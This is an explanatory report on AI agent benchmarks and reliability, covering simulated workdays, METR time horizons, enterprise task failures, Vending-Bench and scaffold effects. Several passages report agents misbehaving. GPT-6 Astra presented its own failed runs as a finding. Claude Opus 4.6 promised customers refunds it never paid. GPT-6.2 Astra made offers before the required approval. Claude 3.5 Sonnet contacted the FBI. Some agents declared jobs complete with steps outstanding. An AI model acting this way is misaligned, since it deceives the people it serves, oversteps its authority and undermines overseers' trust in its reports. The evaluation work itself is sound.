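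When Toolathlon was published, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score, 29.9%, and the best model with downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 13.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 completed all of Suresh Babu and Iyer's much shorter tasks with 100 tools to choose from, so a long list of tools is unlikely to be the main reason it failed tasks in Toolathlon. Both models are from 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to current agents.

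*OdysseyBench*, a Microsoft test by Wang, Han and colleagues, focuses on how agents use information from the past. It has 602 tasks involving Word, Excel, PDF files, email and calendars. The team derived 300 of them from real uses and generated the other 302. In each task, the agent has to pick out what matters from a long history of exchanges before it can start on the documents.

Unlike real workspaces, all of these were built for the test. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compares this with a job interview, where the person who designs the case decides what the candidate sees, whereas an employee joins a company whose databases and history existed long before the task. Two experts may also prepare quite different material for the same task.

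In the study, agents met 76.7% of the criteria when they worked in environments that experts had prepared, and 68.0% when they had access to everything the employee in question could see. This moderate drop of about nine points suggests that scores from prepared workspaces are somewhat too high, even when the tasks themselves are realistic.

### A workday among colleagues

In most of these tests, the agent works alone. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) instead gives it a job in a simulated company for a day. The agent starts with a name, a position and a folder of reference material such as the company handbook. Its work comes from open email threads, earlier commitments, and whatever its colleagues send during the day. The test has 100 tasks in 60 occupations, from customer service to auditing, with 482 colleagues played by a language model. Each colleague has a role,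 some authority and goals that may conflict with the agent's.

Colleagues who improvise could easily make one run harder than the next, and the test would then be unfair. So a colleague gets a turn only when they receive something from the agent or the task's script calls on them. The company's clock advances 30 seconds each time the agent calls the model, however fast the model actually runs. An agent that makes 40 calls to read files uses 20 minutes and may miss a deadline. The researchers discard any run in which a scripted event didn't happen as written.

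A language model then grades the run against a list of things the agent had to do or avoid, and it must quote evidence for each verdict. The researchers tested each task's list by making one reference run that had to pass every check and about seven deliberately wrong runs, each of which had to fail the checks written for it.

In one task, the agent acts as the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. The agent has to update the listings, send the new schedule to the department that places the advertisements, and inform the control room and the newsroom. An advertiser had bought time in the displaced show. Under the advertiser's contract, which is in the agent's files, the agent may not offer a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees in writing.

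GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, did this workday three times. It passed every check in one run. In the other two, it offered the advertiser a new slot before it had the sales manager's approval. It later tried to withdraw one of these offers, but the advertiser had already received it, and the run still failed the check. A program that checked only the final listings and schedule would probably have passed all three runs.

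The best of the eleven models tested passed 68.2% of its runs across all tasks. Of the tasks with three graded runs, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% all three times.

The agent succeeded in every run on half of the tasks, in no run on 16%, and in only some runs on the remaining 34%. If all the tasks had been equally hard, with a 68.2% chance of success on each run, it would have solved about 97% of them at least once and only 32% every time. The failures are therefore concentrated in certain tasks. This would help a user who knew which tasks those were, but for a third of the tasks, one successful trial run is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

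The researchers divided the checks by source of difficulty into technical ones, which the agent can pass alone with the material it has, and organisational ones, which depend on its relationship to other people. On average, the models passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organisational ones. The average was 61.3% for organisational checks that required discretion or fairness.

Agents would presumably fail less than a third of ordinary office tasks, since many of those are duller than the ones tested here. The researchers generated 3,354 tasks and kept 100, each of which at least one of four recent models had failed at least once. They also deliberately kept the technical work easy and made the relations between people difficult.

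People found the workdays hard too. When 54 professionals did the same jobs in the same simulated companies, the average agent outscored them on everything except discretion, where the scores were about equal. The comparison is less favorable to the agents than it looks, because the professionals were new to these invented companies. Someone who has worked at a station for five years knows without opening the contract that the sales manager has to approve a slot.

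A second test, ORGWorld, runs agents through simulated nine-hour workdays, and its results depend heavily on the model. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. The colleagues in ORGWorld have prewritten lines, so they can't respond as freely as those in CoworkerBench. The top scores on the two tests are almost the same, but this may well be a coincidence because the tests are designed so differently.

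### Acting without a request, and holding back

Companies now sell agents that work between requests, but most tests start with a request, so they cannot measure this. *AutoBuddy* (2026) places an agent in one employee's workspace, where it has to discover which tasks need doing. Beforehand, a generator invents the organisation, including its staff, projects and employment histories, and fills its mail, chat, calendars and files. Each employee can see only what someone with their employment history would have access to.

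AutoBuddy gives the agent no request to be graded against, so it computes what the agent should have done from the organisation's records and rules. For each task, this standard specifies the facts that the agent's work must contain, where to deliver it and who may see it. For business records, such as those in sales or customer support, it also specifies the correct final state. An agent can therefore fail by overlooking a task, or by doing it well but sending the result to the wrong people.

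An agent that acts on its own must also leave some things alone. In CoworkerBench, 28.6% of the checks cover things the agent must not do. Barres and colleagues found that when models used more reasoning effort, failures to do something necessary fell by 30%, but failures to hold back fell by only 10%.

A likely explanation is that more reasoning gives an agent more chances to notice a forgotten email, while an agent that sees nothing wrong with an offer has no reason to think about it longer. Apple's researchers found the same tendency in agents that carried on when a request lacked a necessary detail. A higher effort setting is therefore a weak substitute for an approval prompt.

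General improvement in the models may not solve this problem either. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. In CoworkerBench, a model's score on this index had a correlation of 0.30 with its success at keeping confidences, and 0.87 with its success on all the other checks. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together perfectly, and 0 that they are unrelated.) With only eleven models, 0.30 is hard to distinguish from either no relationship or a moderate one. The result is a reason to test discretion separately, but it is too weak to establish that better models will keep leaking secrets.

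Such mistakes are also hard to spot afterwards. When five of the models graded finished runs without the list of checks, four missed more than half of the failures. A scaffold in which a second model reviews the agent's work, like some described earlier, would therefore miss many of these mistakes unless its developer had written down what to look for.

### Real work at a research institute

Tests in simulated offices don't settle how much real work an employer could hand over to agents. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, researcher Anson Ho describes trying to automate parts of his own job in February 2026. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack, and the agent mishandled the footnotes. The agents failed all of his tasks, though Ho predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

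In October the institute repeated the exercise on a larger scale, giving six models 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks involve less email and scheduling than the simulated workdays, but the agent still has to gather its own material and work with several tools.

Epoch AI graded the agents' work by the standard it applies to its employees. Each task has a rubric listing the qualities the finished work should have, and the score is the share of those qualities that the agent's work has. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could leave the task to the agent. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average score of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

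A score of 65% does not mean that the agents could do 65% of the work. Each of these results would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it, and someone has to find the faults before anyone can correct them. The agents may also have earned most of their points on the easier items. For example, they proposed promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

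GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other language models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models can do, a mistake that no check of the final files would catch. In another task, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of the institute's graphic style but still produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read. In general, the agents did better at well-defined work such as programming and data analysis than at work that required them to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples.

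*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 17 November 2026) reports results for six newer models. None met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of capability.

Two Claude models performed at the level of an outside contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt, and miss the most important findings in their own results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make their own work hard to improve without outside criticism.

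"None on any task" understates what agents can do, because Epoch AI drops tasks from its list once agents can do them, leaving only those they can't yet do. Before the October round, the list included making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable one at the first attempt, so Hong and colleagues removed the task, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. The average scores and the number of tasks removed from the list, so far one, are more informative.

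## Why do agents fail more often as tasks get longer?

A longer task gives an agent more chances to make a mistake that ruins the whole task. If mistakes were random and could not be fixed, simple arithmetic would predict how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. That prediction is only roughly right for real agents, because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty and agents can fix some of their mistakes.

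### Small error rates over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, every step has to be right, and the agent can't repair a mistake. Its chance of completing *n* steps is:

P(success) = *p*ⁿ

The length at which its success rate has fallen to *s* is therefore:

*n* = ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*)

| Success per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at 80% success | Length at 50% success |
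|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 4 steps | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 223 steps | 693 steps |

When *p* is close to 1, cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same overall chance of success. A test of single steps would barely show this improvement, because going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point.

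Real agents can often repair a mistake. In the workshop example, the agent undid the swap of two talks, but had to send a second email to 60 people. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, an error rate of 1% per step effectively becomes 0.1%, and the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. But this only helps with mistakes that can still be undone. The agent at the simulated television station tried to withdraw its offer to the advertiser, who had already received it.

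Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, made a similar argument about time in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of a task, however far it has got. The minutes are those that a person would need for the work. Success then halves at regular intervals, like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

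P(success on a task of length *t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *h* is the agent's half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. For it to succeed 80% of the time, the tasks can take a person no more than 0.32*h*, or 19 minutes. For a 99% success rate, the limit is 52 seconds.

Ord found that a constant hazard rate described METR's early data on AI agents fairly well. In the same data, people's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, perhaps because people were better at noticing and correcting their own mistakes.

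### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The risk of a mistake may also rise during a task. Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and named some of the words each turn. The model had to look up those words' numbers and add them to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong total could only come from poor execution. Models that were almost perfect at the start became less accurate as the turns went on.

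Either the growing length of the record or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured the model's accuracy at the same late turn. The more wrong answers the record contained, the more likely the model was to add another. They call this effect self-conditioning. One would expect it from a system trained to continue text, since a page of wrong sums is quite likely to continue with another wrong sum.

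Larger models coped better with long records, but they were still prone to self-conditioning. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it, and GPT-5 carried out more than a thousand steps in one turn. The leading models of late 2026 all reason this way, so the effect probably matters less now. Reasoning doesn't stop an early mistake from causing later ones, though. If an agent writes down the wrong date for a workshop in week 1, each later step that relies on the note will be wrong, however carefully the agent carries it out.

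Self-conditioning makes the hazard rise during a task, which would affect how success rates fall with task length. If the hazard grew in proportion to time, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time would be 0.57 of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 0.32 if the hazard were constant. METR publishes both lengths for many models, so this ratio can be checked.

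### How METR measures the time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines length as the time a human expert takes to do the task, not the time the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Until November 2026, METR used 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It paid professionals to attempt them under time pressure, usually about four attempts per task, and used the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one engineer needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks, because too few people succeeded or it had no usable times.

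Each agent then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program marks every run as a pass or a fail. METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success on a task of length *t*) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

The fit finds the two numbers *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls on either side of it. Setting the formula to 80% and solving for *t* gives:

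80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

METR gives large families of similar tasks less weight per task, so that twenty variations on one theme don't dominate the result.

A task has to be a coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

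The people METR hires start without background knowledge of the task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project might finish much sooner. METR also expects horizons to differ greatly between fields and has found that agents do worse on messier work, so an eight-hour horizon on its software tasks is no reason to think that an agent could do a secretary's work for a day.

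### The horizons at 50% and 80%

If an agent's hazard is constant, its 80% horizon should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. tdo (2025), in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's two horizons for GPT-5 and o3. A METR analysis from March 2026 puts Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours and implies an 80% horizon of slightly more than one hour.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon predicted by a constant hazard |
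|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 min | 37 s | 0.15 | 77 s |
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | just over 1 h | about 0.1 | almost 4 h |

METR estimated these figures at different times and on slightly different sets of tasks, but all four ratios are clearly below 0.32. Compared with what a constant hazard predicts for the same 50% horizon, the agents succeed less often on short tasks and more often on long ones.

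Differences in difficulty between tasks would produce this pattern even if the hazard were constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The difficult half accounts for most of the failures on short tasks, and nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half.

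Repeated runs show that an agent's chance of success differs greatly between tasks. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon. GPT-5 passed about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of passing each task in each of six runs, about 3% of the tasks would have had the same result all six times.

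Recovery can also lower the ratio, if longer tasks give the agent more chances to notice a mistake and go back and fix it. METR's pass-or-fail results don't show how often this happens, because a run with three repaired mistakes counts the same as a run with none.

Part of the gap also comes from the fitted curve. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on easy ones make its slope shallower. To measure this effect, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. The changed results were strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours, which raised the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon to at least 0.22.

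Noise in the task lengths skews the results in the same direction. METR estimates that four out of five attempts by its professionals took between a third of a task's true length and three times that length. The experts' estimates of task length are even noisier. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are probably overestimated on the whole, as the highest values in noisy data tend to be. One very uncertain correction for this noise would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%.

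A constant-hazard model is therefore useful for showing how far a 50% horizon is from dependable work, though if anything it overestimates the agents' reliability. It is less useful for explaining why agents fail, because most of the variation in METR's data is between tasks, and an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again.

### Why METR replaced its tasks

A test needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which an agent's success rate crosses 50% to find that length. METR's longest tasks took less than 30 hours, and only a few came near that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, also notes that the human times for the long tasks are more often guessed than measured.

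Because there are so few long tasks, a handful of them can change the result substantially. METR had published the instructions and solutions for 34 of its tasks. Excluding these cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which it did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of them.

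In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had previously solved in METR's tests. It still sometimes misread complicated instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success.

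By the autumn, METR was judging new models partly on other evidence. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose answers can be checked. It based this mainly on one task, training a small language model quickly on a budget, and on information from Anthropic.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, presents METR's new results for public models. The new task set includes much longer tasks, with estimated human times, and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that the best models can complete has been doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. According to Cotra,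 it doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025.

This is faster than people close to the measurements expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance to anything over 40. However, a model that succeeds 50% of the time on tasks of one working week (40 hours) may succeed 80% of the time only on much shorter tasks. If the ratios between the two horizons for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 still held, its 80% horizon would be between four and seven hours.

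Models did less well on open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when results can't be checked quickly and automatically. Agents showed the same weakness in the office tests, where they passed far more of the technical checks than of those that depended on dealing with other people.

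How fast time horizons are growing is better established than how long they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or too short by the typical difference between two people, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects every model equally changes all the horizons by the same factor, so the doubling time stays the same.

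### Does length measure difficulty?

Every time horizon relies on the assumption that tasks get harder for AI in a regular way as they take people longer. In METR's formula, each doubling of a task's length lowers an agent's odds of success by the same factor, whether from two minutes to four or from five hours to ten. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption in October with METR's data on 26 models and the original 228 tasks.

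The two statisticians, both at Berkeley, used item-response theory, a method from educational testing. An exam board that knows which pupils answered which questions can estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. Nguyen and Fithian treated the models as pupils and the tasks as questions. They then let the relation between length and difficulty follow a flexible curve instead of a straight line:

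P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*ability* − *β* × *difficulty*))

*difficulty* = *f*(length) + an effect of the task's family + an effect of the task itself

The curve *f* rose fairly steadily over most of the range but was almost flat between two and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for the models than two-minute ones. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's chart.

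They tested whether the flexible curve described the data better by dividing the task families into five groups and predicting each group's results from the other four. The flexible curve's predictions were more accurate than the straight-line model's on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

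The critique therefore changes the early part of METR's chart more than the recent part, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. To their surprise, they found that their estimates of ability could be rescaled to match METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore reflect general ability on these tasks well, even where its conversion into minutes is wrong.

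There is no particular reason to expect the relation between a task's length and its difficulty to stay regular beyond 30 hours. A 200-hour task might be long because it is intricate, or because it contains a lot of routine work that an agent could do easily. Nguyen and Fithian wrote before METR's November update, but its longer tasks are the kind they had in mind.

Length also seems to predict success less well outside software. METR found only a weak relation between the two in video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues (2026), cited by Nguyen and Fithian, found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. So an office agent could complete a three-hour spreadsheet analysis but fail at a ten-minute request that depends on an unwritten rule about who may see the spreadsheet.

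### Plans with missing steps

Experiments that change one thing at a time show more clearly what goes wrong. In *ENTERPRISEOPS-GYM*, Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026) built a simulated company with 512 tools and 1,150 tasks. The tasks cover email, calendars, team chat, files, customer service, human resources and IT support, and some combine several of these. People who know this kind of work wrote the tasks and carried them out by hand, in about nine steps on average and at most 34. After an agent attempted a task, a program checked the final state of the company's databases, including whether the agent had broken any rules.

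Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 14 models, completing 37.4% of tasks. On tasks that took the experts four steps, closed-weight models succeeded about 35% of the time on average. Their average success rate fell to just under 20% on tasks that took 16 steps.

Under the compounding formula, a success rate of 35% over four steps means 77% per step, which gives a success rate of only 1.5% over 16 steps. The models succeeded more than ten times as often as that. Many of the four-step tasks must have failed for reasons that had little to do with length and were not four times as common in the longer tasks.

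One of the tasks gives an example of such a reason. The user asks the agent to check a support case, attach the right help article if it is missing, and email the customer a proposed solution. A company rule requires the label "suggested" for any article found by automatic search. The agent found the article this way but labelled it "resolution". It also never sent the email, because the request didn't include the customer's address. The case record contained a contact ID, which led to the contact, then to the user account, and then to the address.

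Malay and colleagues looked through runs in which agents had made some progress before failing, and found four recurring kinds of failure:

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Missing lookup | The agent creates a record without first fetching what it depends on, such as a human-resources topic that belongs to no category |
| Missing follow-up | The agent changes the status of something and omits the further action that company rules then require |
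| Wrong ID | The agent passes on an identifier that it has not verified |
| Early finish | The agent reports that the job is complete while steps are still outstanding |

A wrong ID is the error most like the random slip in the compounding formula, although agents in the earlier Lark calendar test made this mistake systematically. In the other three cases, the agent leaves out a step it should have known about. Longer tasks usually have more such steps, but the number depends as much on the company's rules as on the length of the work. The agents did worst on checks of permissions and procedures.

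To find out how much a better plan would help, the researchers gave agents plans to follow. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one set, and the experts who had designed the tasks wrote the other. In customer service the results were as follows:

| Model carrying out the task | No separate plan | Plan by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Plan by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.7% | 27.4% | 55.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 7.1% | 19.6% | 42.2% |
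| Qwen3-30B | 5.4% | 15.2% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.8% | 16.8% | 37.2% |

The human plans raised the three weaker models' scores by 14 to 35 percentage points across customer service, human resources and IT support. Sonnet 4.5 gained 39 points in customer service. Qwen3-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, did more than twice as well with a human plan as Sonnet 4.5 did without one.

Malay and colleagues conclude that planning, rather than execution, is the main bottleneck. Their results with human plans probably overstate the importance of planning somewhat, because the people who wrote the plans had already completed each task in the simulated company. They could include details such as the fact that the customer's address was three lookups away, which a planner seeing the task for the first time would have to discover. Execution also remains a problem, since Sonnet 4.5 failed 44%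 of the customer-service tasks and two-thirds of the IT support tasks even with a human plan.

Dividing the work did not help much. When the scaffold split Sonnet 4.5's plan into subtasks and gave each to a subagent, the model's success rate, compared with having no plan, was about the same in customer service, slightly higher in IT support and lower in human resources. This is probably because the steps in these tasks depend heavily on each other.

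More reasoning helped in some kinds of work. GPT-OSS-120B, a model from OpenAI with downloadable weights, completed 8.7% of the calendar tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 35.6% at its highest. In IT support, its completion rate rose from 1.1% at the lowest setting to 6.1% at the medium setting, and reasoning beyond that brought no further improvement.

These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 would presumably do much better. The scores are more likely to become outdated than the comparison between plans, since agents in newer tests still overlook what a colleague or a company rule requires.

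### Misleading tools and impossible requests

Malay and colleagues found that giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 extra tools made practically no difference to how often it failed. In most of their runs, they supplied only the tools that a task needed. When they added five, ten or 15 others, chosen to look as relevant as possible, the model's success rate rose by 0.1, 2.4 and 0.6 percentage points respectively. This agrees with the earlier experiment on tool lists, in which the stronger models also coped with a hundred tools.

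Agents had more trouble with the 30 tasks, out of 1,150, that were impossible because a necessary tool did not exist, a rule forbade the request, or a person or system was unavailable. The right response was to refuse and change nothing. GPT-5.2, at its low reasoning setting, did best, with correct responses in 53.9% of runs, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.5.

A blocked step is more dangerous in the middle of a long task than at the beginning. Suppose an agent has to move a meeting, rebook the room and tell the guests, but doesn't have permission to change the room booking. If it checks its permissions first, it can report the problem before changing anything. If it finds out after moving the meeting, it has to choose between moving the meeting back and leaving it at a time when the room is taken.

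### Losing the thread over a simulated year

Each EnterpriseOps-Gym task ends after a few dozen steps. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs tested agents over thousands of steps by having them run a simulated vending machine. An agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash. None of this is difficult, and a day's work takes only a few tool calls. But the agent has to keep doing it for months, with a limited context window and some tools for taking notes.

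Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with about $2,200 in money and stock on average over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for about five hours, reached $844. Yet in its worst run Sonnet sold nothing and finished with less than it had started with. Every model had some runs that went wrong, usually after a small misunderstanding. For instance, an agent would assume that a delivery had arrived on the promised day, try to stock the machine, and fail.

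A person would check the storeroom and wait a day. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that its business had failed and declared it closed. The simulation kept charging $2 a day, as designed, and the agent reported this to the FBI as a financial crime. Each message followed plausibly from the ones before it, much as in self-conditioning, but the record as a whole no longer matched the state of the machine.

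The researchers found no clear connection between agents breaking down and the context window filling up, although they had expected agents to fail when older material dropped out. The agent often still had the information it needed to recover, so compaction and better notes are unlikely to fully fix this kind of failure.

Newer models are much steadier. Andon Labs followed up with *Vending-Bench 2*, which runs for a simulated year and adds suppliers who overcharge, deliver late or go out of business. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro turned its $500 into about $5,500 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026, partly by promising customers refunds that it didn't pay. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn around $63,000 in the simulated year. These agents kept the business going to the end and fell short mostly because of mediocre decisions, such as accepting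 a supplier's price when a better one was available.

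## How much of an agent's performance comes from the scaffold?

A model can't do tasks such as moving a meeting without a scaffold, so it is more useful to compare two working scaffolds around the same model than to compare a scaffold with none. In most recent tests, replacing one good scaffold with another changed the success rate by a few percentage points and often changed the cost far more. But the success rate can differ by more than 20 points when the model works badly with one of the scaffolds.

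A benchmark score therefore depends partly on elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Elicitation includes choosing the scaffold, writing its instructions and allowing enough tokens. Starace cites an example from 2025 in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from solving 33% of problems with little elicitation to 62.2% with more on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software.

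### Three scaffolds on general-assistant questions

Answering a question in GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, may involve searching the web, reading a file and running code, but the answer itself is short enough for a program to check. For a paper that appeared in June 2026, Starace gave five models 53 of the easier questions and 86 of the harder ones, having published his predictions and methods beforehand. Each model tried each question three times with a ReAct scaffold, a planner-actor-rater scaffold, and one in which the model first writes a plan without tools and then carries it out. The results for the harder questions were as follows, with scores in brackets leaving out runs that a software fault had ended:

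| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 70% (84%) | 66% (82%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 62% (74%) | 60% (71%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 43% (51%) | 22% (24%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The 28-point gap mentioned earlier is between Opus 4.7's scores of 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner-actor-rater scaffold. During the experiment, Anthropic's service began returning an error code that the test software couldn't process. The error ended 43 of Opus's 258 planner-actor-rater runs on these questions, but none of its ReAct runs. The 84% excludes those 43 runs, and counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points.

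Leaving out the runs that hit this error assumes that they would otherwise have gone as well as the rest. They may have been harder than average, because the error arose when an agent tried to open a web page whose address had already dropped out of its context, which is more likely in long runs. The true gap is probably between 14 and 28 points.

The scaffold's design may not explain all of the difference in scores, because the ReAct agents worked with a web browser, while the two planning scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Between the two planning scaffolds, Opus's scores differ by only one to four points. Haiku, however, scored at least 20 points lower with planner-then-executor than with planner-actor-rater, and Gemini scored 11 points higher. So the design matters for some models, but which design works better depends on the model.

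Starace also ran all five models with reasoning off, to save money. A model that reasons before it acts already does some planning, so a separate planner might have helped less if reasoning had been on.

He had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Excluding the faulty runs, this was true of the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. But on the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus's gap on the easier questions may have been small because it had little room to improve on them.

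### A hundredfold difference in cost

In August, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which lists agents' accuracy and cost. Their data cover 18 models on benchmarks in areas such as programming, web browsing and scientific work. Most of the benchmarks have a specialist scaffold. The leaderboard also runs the models in a generalist scaffold, where they take every action by writing Python code.

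In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold matched the generalist scaffold's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold a year, so this saving is equivalent to roughly two years of progress. On GAIA, switching to a specialist scaffold made some models cheaper and more accurate, but others less accurate or more expensive. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, the specialist scaffold helped every model.

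Gundlach and colleagues then asked whether models or scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy. They first converted each accuracy *p* to a different scale:

logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

On this scale, an improvement from 94% to 95% counts almost five times as much as one from 50% to 51%, because the last few tasks are usually the hardest. A statistical model using only the benchmark and the cost of each run explained about 52% of the variation. Adding scaffold names improved the fit more than adding language model names.

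That result applies to the models and scaffolds on this leaderboard. The choice of model would look more important in a sample that included a few very weak models, or one in which the scaffolds were nearly identical. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) cites another comparison, Exgentic, in which the model explained more of the variation than the agent's design did. Most of the specialist scaffolds on the leaderboard appear on only one benchmark, so they may be too closely fitted to it to do well on others.

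### Small differences between coding scaffolds

METR had measured time horizons using simple scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. Some readers suspected that its estimates were too low, because Anthropic and OpenAI had put far more work into their own scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. In February, METR therefore remeasured the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

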